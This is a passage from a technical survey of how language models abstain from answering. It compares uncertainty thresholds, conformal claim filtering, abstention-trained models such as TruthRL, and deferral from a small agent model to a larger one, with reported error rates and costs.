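A threshold cannot separate outputs with the same score. If 60% of outputs tie for the lowest uncertainty, the system can answer either none of the requests or at least 60% of them. Semantic entropy often produces such ties, as with Qwen's zero-entropy answers on TriviaQA. With ten samples, its discrete version can take at most 42 different values, one for each combination of sizes the groups of answers can have.

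Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, ran into this problem when they compared abstention methods at the same coverage. Their own method fine-tunes five versions of a model and answers only if one answer's lowest probability across the versions is higher than every alternative's highest probability. With Gemma 2 9B, it answered 47.6% of questions about short passages. Semantic entropy was zero for most of the questions, so no threshold on it could bring coverage down to 47.6%.

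They then replaced the passages with wrong ones, so the system should have refused to answer. Their method's coverage fell to 3.6%, while semantic entropy still let the system answer most of the questions, even at its lowest possible coverage. Semantic entropy's higher starting coverage explains part of this difference.

Breaking ties at random gives the intended coverage, but ranking tied outputs by a second score, such as sequence probability, may leave fewer errors among the accepted outputs.

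Manchingal and colleagues' method has an implicit threshold that the operator did not choose, although they describe it as having none. In their tests, it made almost the same decisions as a version of Chow's rule in which the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, which corresponds to t = 0.5.

### Withholding single claims

Claim-conditioned probability and other claim-level scores can identify doubtful claims in a long answer, but they give no guarantee about the claims that remain. Two methods from 2024, one by Mohri and Hashimoto and the other by Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, add such a guarantee.

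In the basic procedure, the operator splits each calibration answer into claims, has people label them as true or false, and finds the most lenient threshold that removes all the false claims in that answer. Suppose the operator has 99 calibration answers and wants a 90% chance that everything released from a new answer is true. They sort the 99 thresholds from most lenient to strictest and use the 90th. If the new answer comes from the same source as the calibration answers, the threshold it needs is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the list. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no stricter than the chosen one.

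Lee and colleagues object that labelling every claim is expensive. Wang and colleagues note that the filter can remove many accurate claims and leave a vague answer. An answer with no claims left counts as error-free, so the guarantee means little unless the operator also measures how much useful text remains.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In Chow's rule this corresponds to t = 0, so a guess with any chance of being right is better than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that nine of ten popular benchmarks use this scoring. They argue that developers teach models to guess by optimising them for these benchmarks.

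One proposal is to state the threshold t and the penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t), in each question's instructions. But stating the threshold may not be enough. When Terven and colleagues put thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 in Qwen3-14B's instructions, it still answered 79.4% of the TriviaQA questions, and 42.9% of those answers were wrong.

Lei and colleagues found that models can get better at answering while getting worse at abstaining. They mixed answerable questions with questions that a model should decline, for example because of a false premise. With reasoning turned on, MiMo V2.5 correctly answered 73.7% of the answerable questions, up from 60.5%, but it declined only 57.6% of the questions it should have declined, down from 82.1%. One would expect this pattern if training rewards answers and not refusals, though the test does not show that these rewards caused it.

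### Training a model to abstain

Developers can instead build abstention into the training reward. The TruthRL method, for example, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The trained model then answers or abstains on its own, so the operator has no threshold to adjust.

A comparison with thresholding must be made at the same coverage (the share of questions answered). *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with two imaginary models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second gives more right answers but more wrong ones too. It might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most certain about.

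One study compared three training methods against thresholding, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. For each trained model, it set the threshold so that the filtered model answered the same share of questions as the trained one. The table gives the average error rate among the answers.

| Training method | Trained to abstain | Original model, semantic entropy | Original model, trained predictor | Model trained for accuracy, trained predictor |
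|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

A filter on the original model was better than R-Tuning and UCPO but worse than TruthRL. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues split the error rate into parts. Let r be the original model's error rate, c the coverage and N the number of questions. Let a be the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it spoiled, and let g be the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. Then

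error rate among released answers = r/c − a/(cN) − g × (1 − c)/c

Suppose the original model is wrong on 40% of questions, and the system withholds answers to 30% of all questions, of which the original model got 84% wrong. The error rate among the released answers is (0.40 − 0.30 × 0.84)/0.70, or 21%. If training also corrects a net 3.5 answers per 100 questions, the error rate falls to 16%.

On average, the original model got 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined wrong, compared with 84.6% of those declined using semantic entropy. TruthRL therefore chose when to abstain about as well as semantic entropy did, and its advantage came from better answers. The figure for a filter based on average token probability was only 59.5%, so a comparison with that filter alone would have made TruthRL seem better at abstaining.

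This led Zhang and colleagues to train the models only for accuracy and then add a filter (results in the last column). Compared with three versions of TruthRL, their method had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its error rate across all 27 was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. The advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where it was 5.05 points; on the other two models, their method was 0.3 points worse on average. Their method is therefore roughly as accurate as TruthRL, but it still lets the operator change the coverage. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5 required training each version separately and moved coverage by less than five points in eight of nine cases.

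Terven and colleagues found a larger advantage for filtering. One of their models trained to abstain answered 31.0% of the TriviaQA questions and got 25.7% of those wrong. The selector released 30.9% of the original model's answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. The selector learned from about four times as many questions, so the comparison does not show that training to abstain is inherently worse.

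They also point out a weakness in this kind of training, which compares several replies to the same question and rewards those that score above the group's average. If every reply is an attempted answer, raising t lowers all the scores equally, so the comparison stays the same. The model therefore learns about the threshold only from questions on which it sometimes abstains.

### What happens to rejected requests

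A system can send a rejected request to a person, return it to the user with a question, or pass it to a more capable model. The last option, called deferral, lets the system use a cheap model for most of its work.

Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, tested deferral with agents, language models that carry out a task over many steps. At each step, a smaller model proposes an action. If its uncertainty is above the threshold, a larger model chooses the action instead. They used 100 practice runs to set the threshold, aiming for an average of five calls to the larger model per run. Because this is a coverage target, they needed no grades to set the threshold.

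The table gives the share of tasks completed when Qwen3-80B deferred to GPT-5.2, with perplexity as the score. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, and in MiniGrid the agent must find a key and unlock a door.

| Test | Small model alone | Random deferral | Deferral by uncertainty | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 68.3% | 77.0% | 80.8% | 78.3% |
| MiniGrid | 85.5% | 93.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% |

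On ALFWorld, deferring about 15% of the steps was enough to match the larger model. The 400 tasks cost about $16 with deferral, compared with $45 for the larger model alone and $9 for the smaller one. On MiniGrid, deferral closed most of the gap between the two models.

Much of the gain came from using a better model for some of the steps, since random deferral also helped a lot. The uncertainty score added 3.8 points on ALFWorld and 2 on MiniGrid, and in any one test a difference that small could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation, however, because Piatrashyn and colleagues report an advantage over random deferral for every pair of models they tried.

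The score worked best on the text of the chosen action, where perplexity had a PRR of 0.40, compared with 0.19 on the preceding reasoning. On ALFWorld, most deferrals came late in a run. The smaller model's uncertainty rose as a run went wrong, so the larger model often took over only after several bad steps.

Deferral also changes the requests that follow. After the larger model acts, the smaller one may face situations that didn't come up in the practice runs, so the number of deferrals can differ from the target. Piatrashyn and colleagues found that this effect was small, and suggest setting the threshold on runs with deferral switched on.
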